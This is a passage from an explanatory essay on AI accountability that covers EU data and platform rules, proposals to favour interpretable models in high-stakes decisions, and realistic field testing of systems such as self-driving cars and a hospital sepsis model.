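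Cristianini thought society was unlikely to accept all the burdens of explicit models or trial-quality data, but thought limits on implicit feedback were reasonable. By December 2026 the European Union had adopted parts of these ideas. The AI Act's data rules, which do not apply yet, come closest to Cristianini's remedy for data from the wild, but they do not require a certificate for each dataset.

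Lawmakers have made less progress in remedying the lack of causal models. Rudin notes that the EU's data protection law requires only an explanation, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate. Rudin would instead forbid companies to sell a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task, which would cost much less and let buyers compare the two directly.

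The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not use profiling. This lets users avoid some uses of implicit feedback, but platforms may still learn from that feedback elsewhere. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings suggests that learning only from explicit feedback would not guarantee good results either.

### Experiments in real settings

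Explanations usually come after a system has made a decision, but someone choosing whether to use the system needs to know how it will behave. Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati, also writing in *Machines We Trust*, therefore propose "explorative experiments", in which engineers would try a system in realistic settings and vary the conditions without starting from a precise hypothesis. For a self-driving car, these conditions would include bad light, sudden rain and pedestrians who ignore the rules. Amigoni and Schiaffonati think that carefully chosen settings would let engineers extend the results to similar cases.

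Politi objects that engineers may misjudge which cases are similar. A street that looks like the test street to them may differ in something the car's software depends on. An AI system may also learn from the experiment and change its behaviour, which makes the results hard to interpret and leaves it unclear when the experiment has ended. Developers can avoid this by keeping the model unchanged during the experiment and releasing exactly that version. Misjudged similarity is harder to avoid, because a learned shortcut may depend on a feature that nobody thought to compare.

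Politi also finds it hard to imagine such experiments for medical decision support, but hospitals already do something close to them. Mass General Brigham, for example, ran Epic's revised sepsis model silently, which tested its predictions under local conditions at little risk. A silent run doesn't show how doctors respond to alerts. To learn that, a hospital has to show the scores to some of its staff and decide beforehand what result would make it stop the trial.
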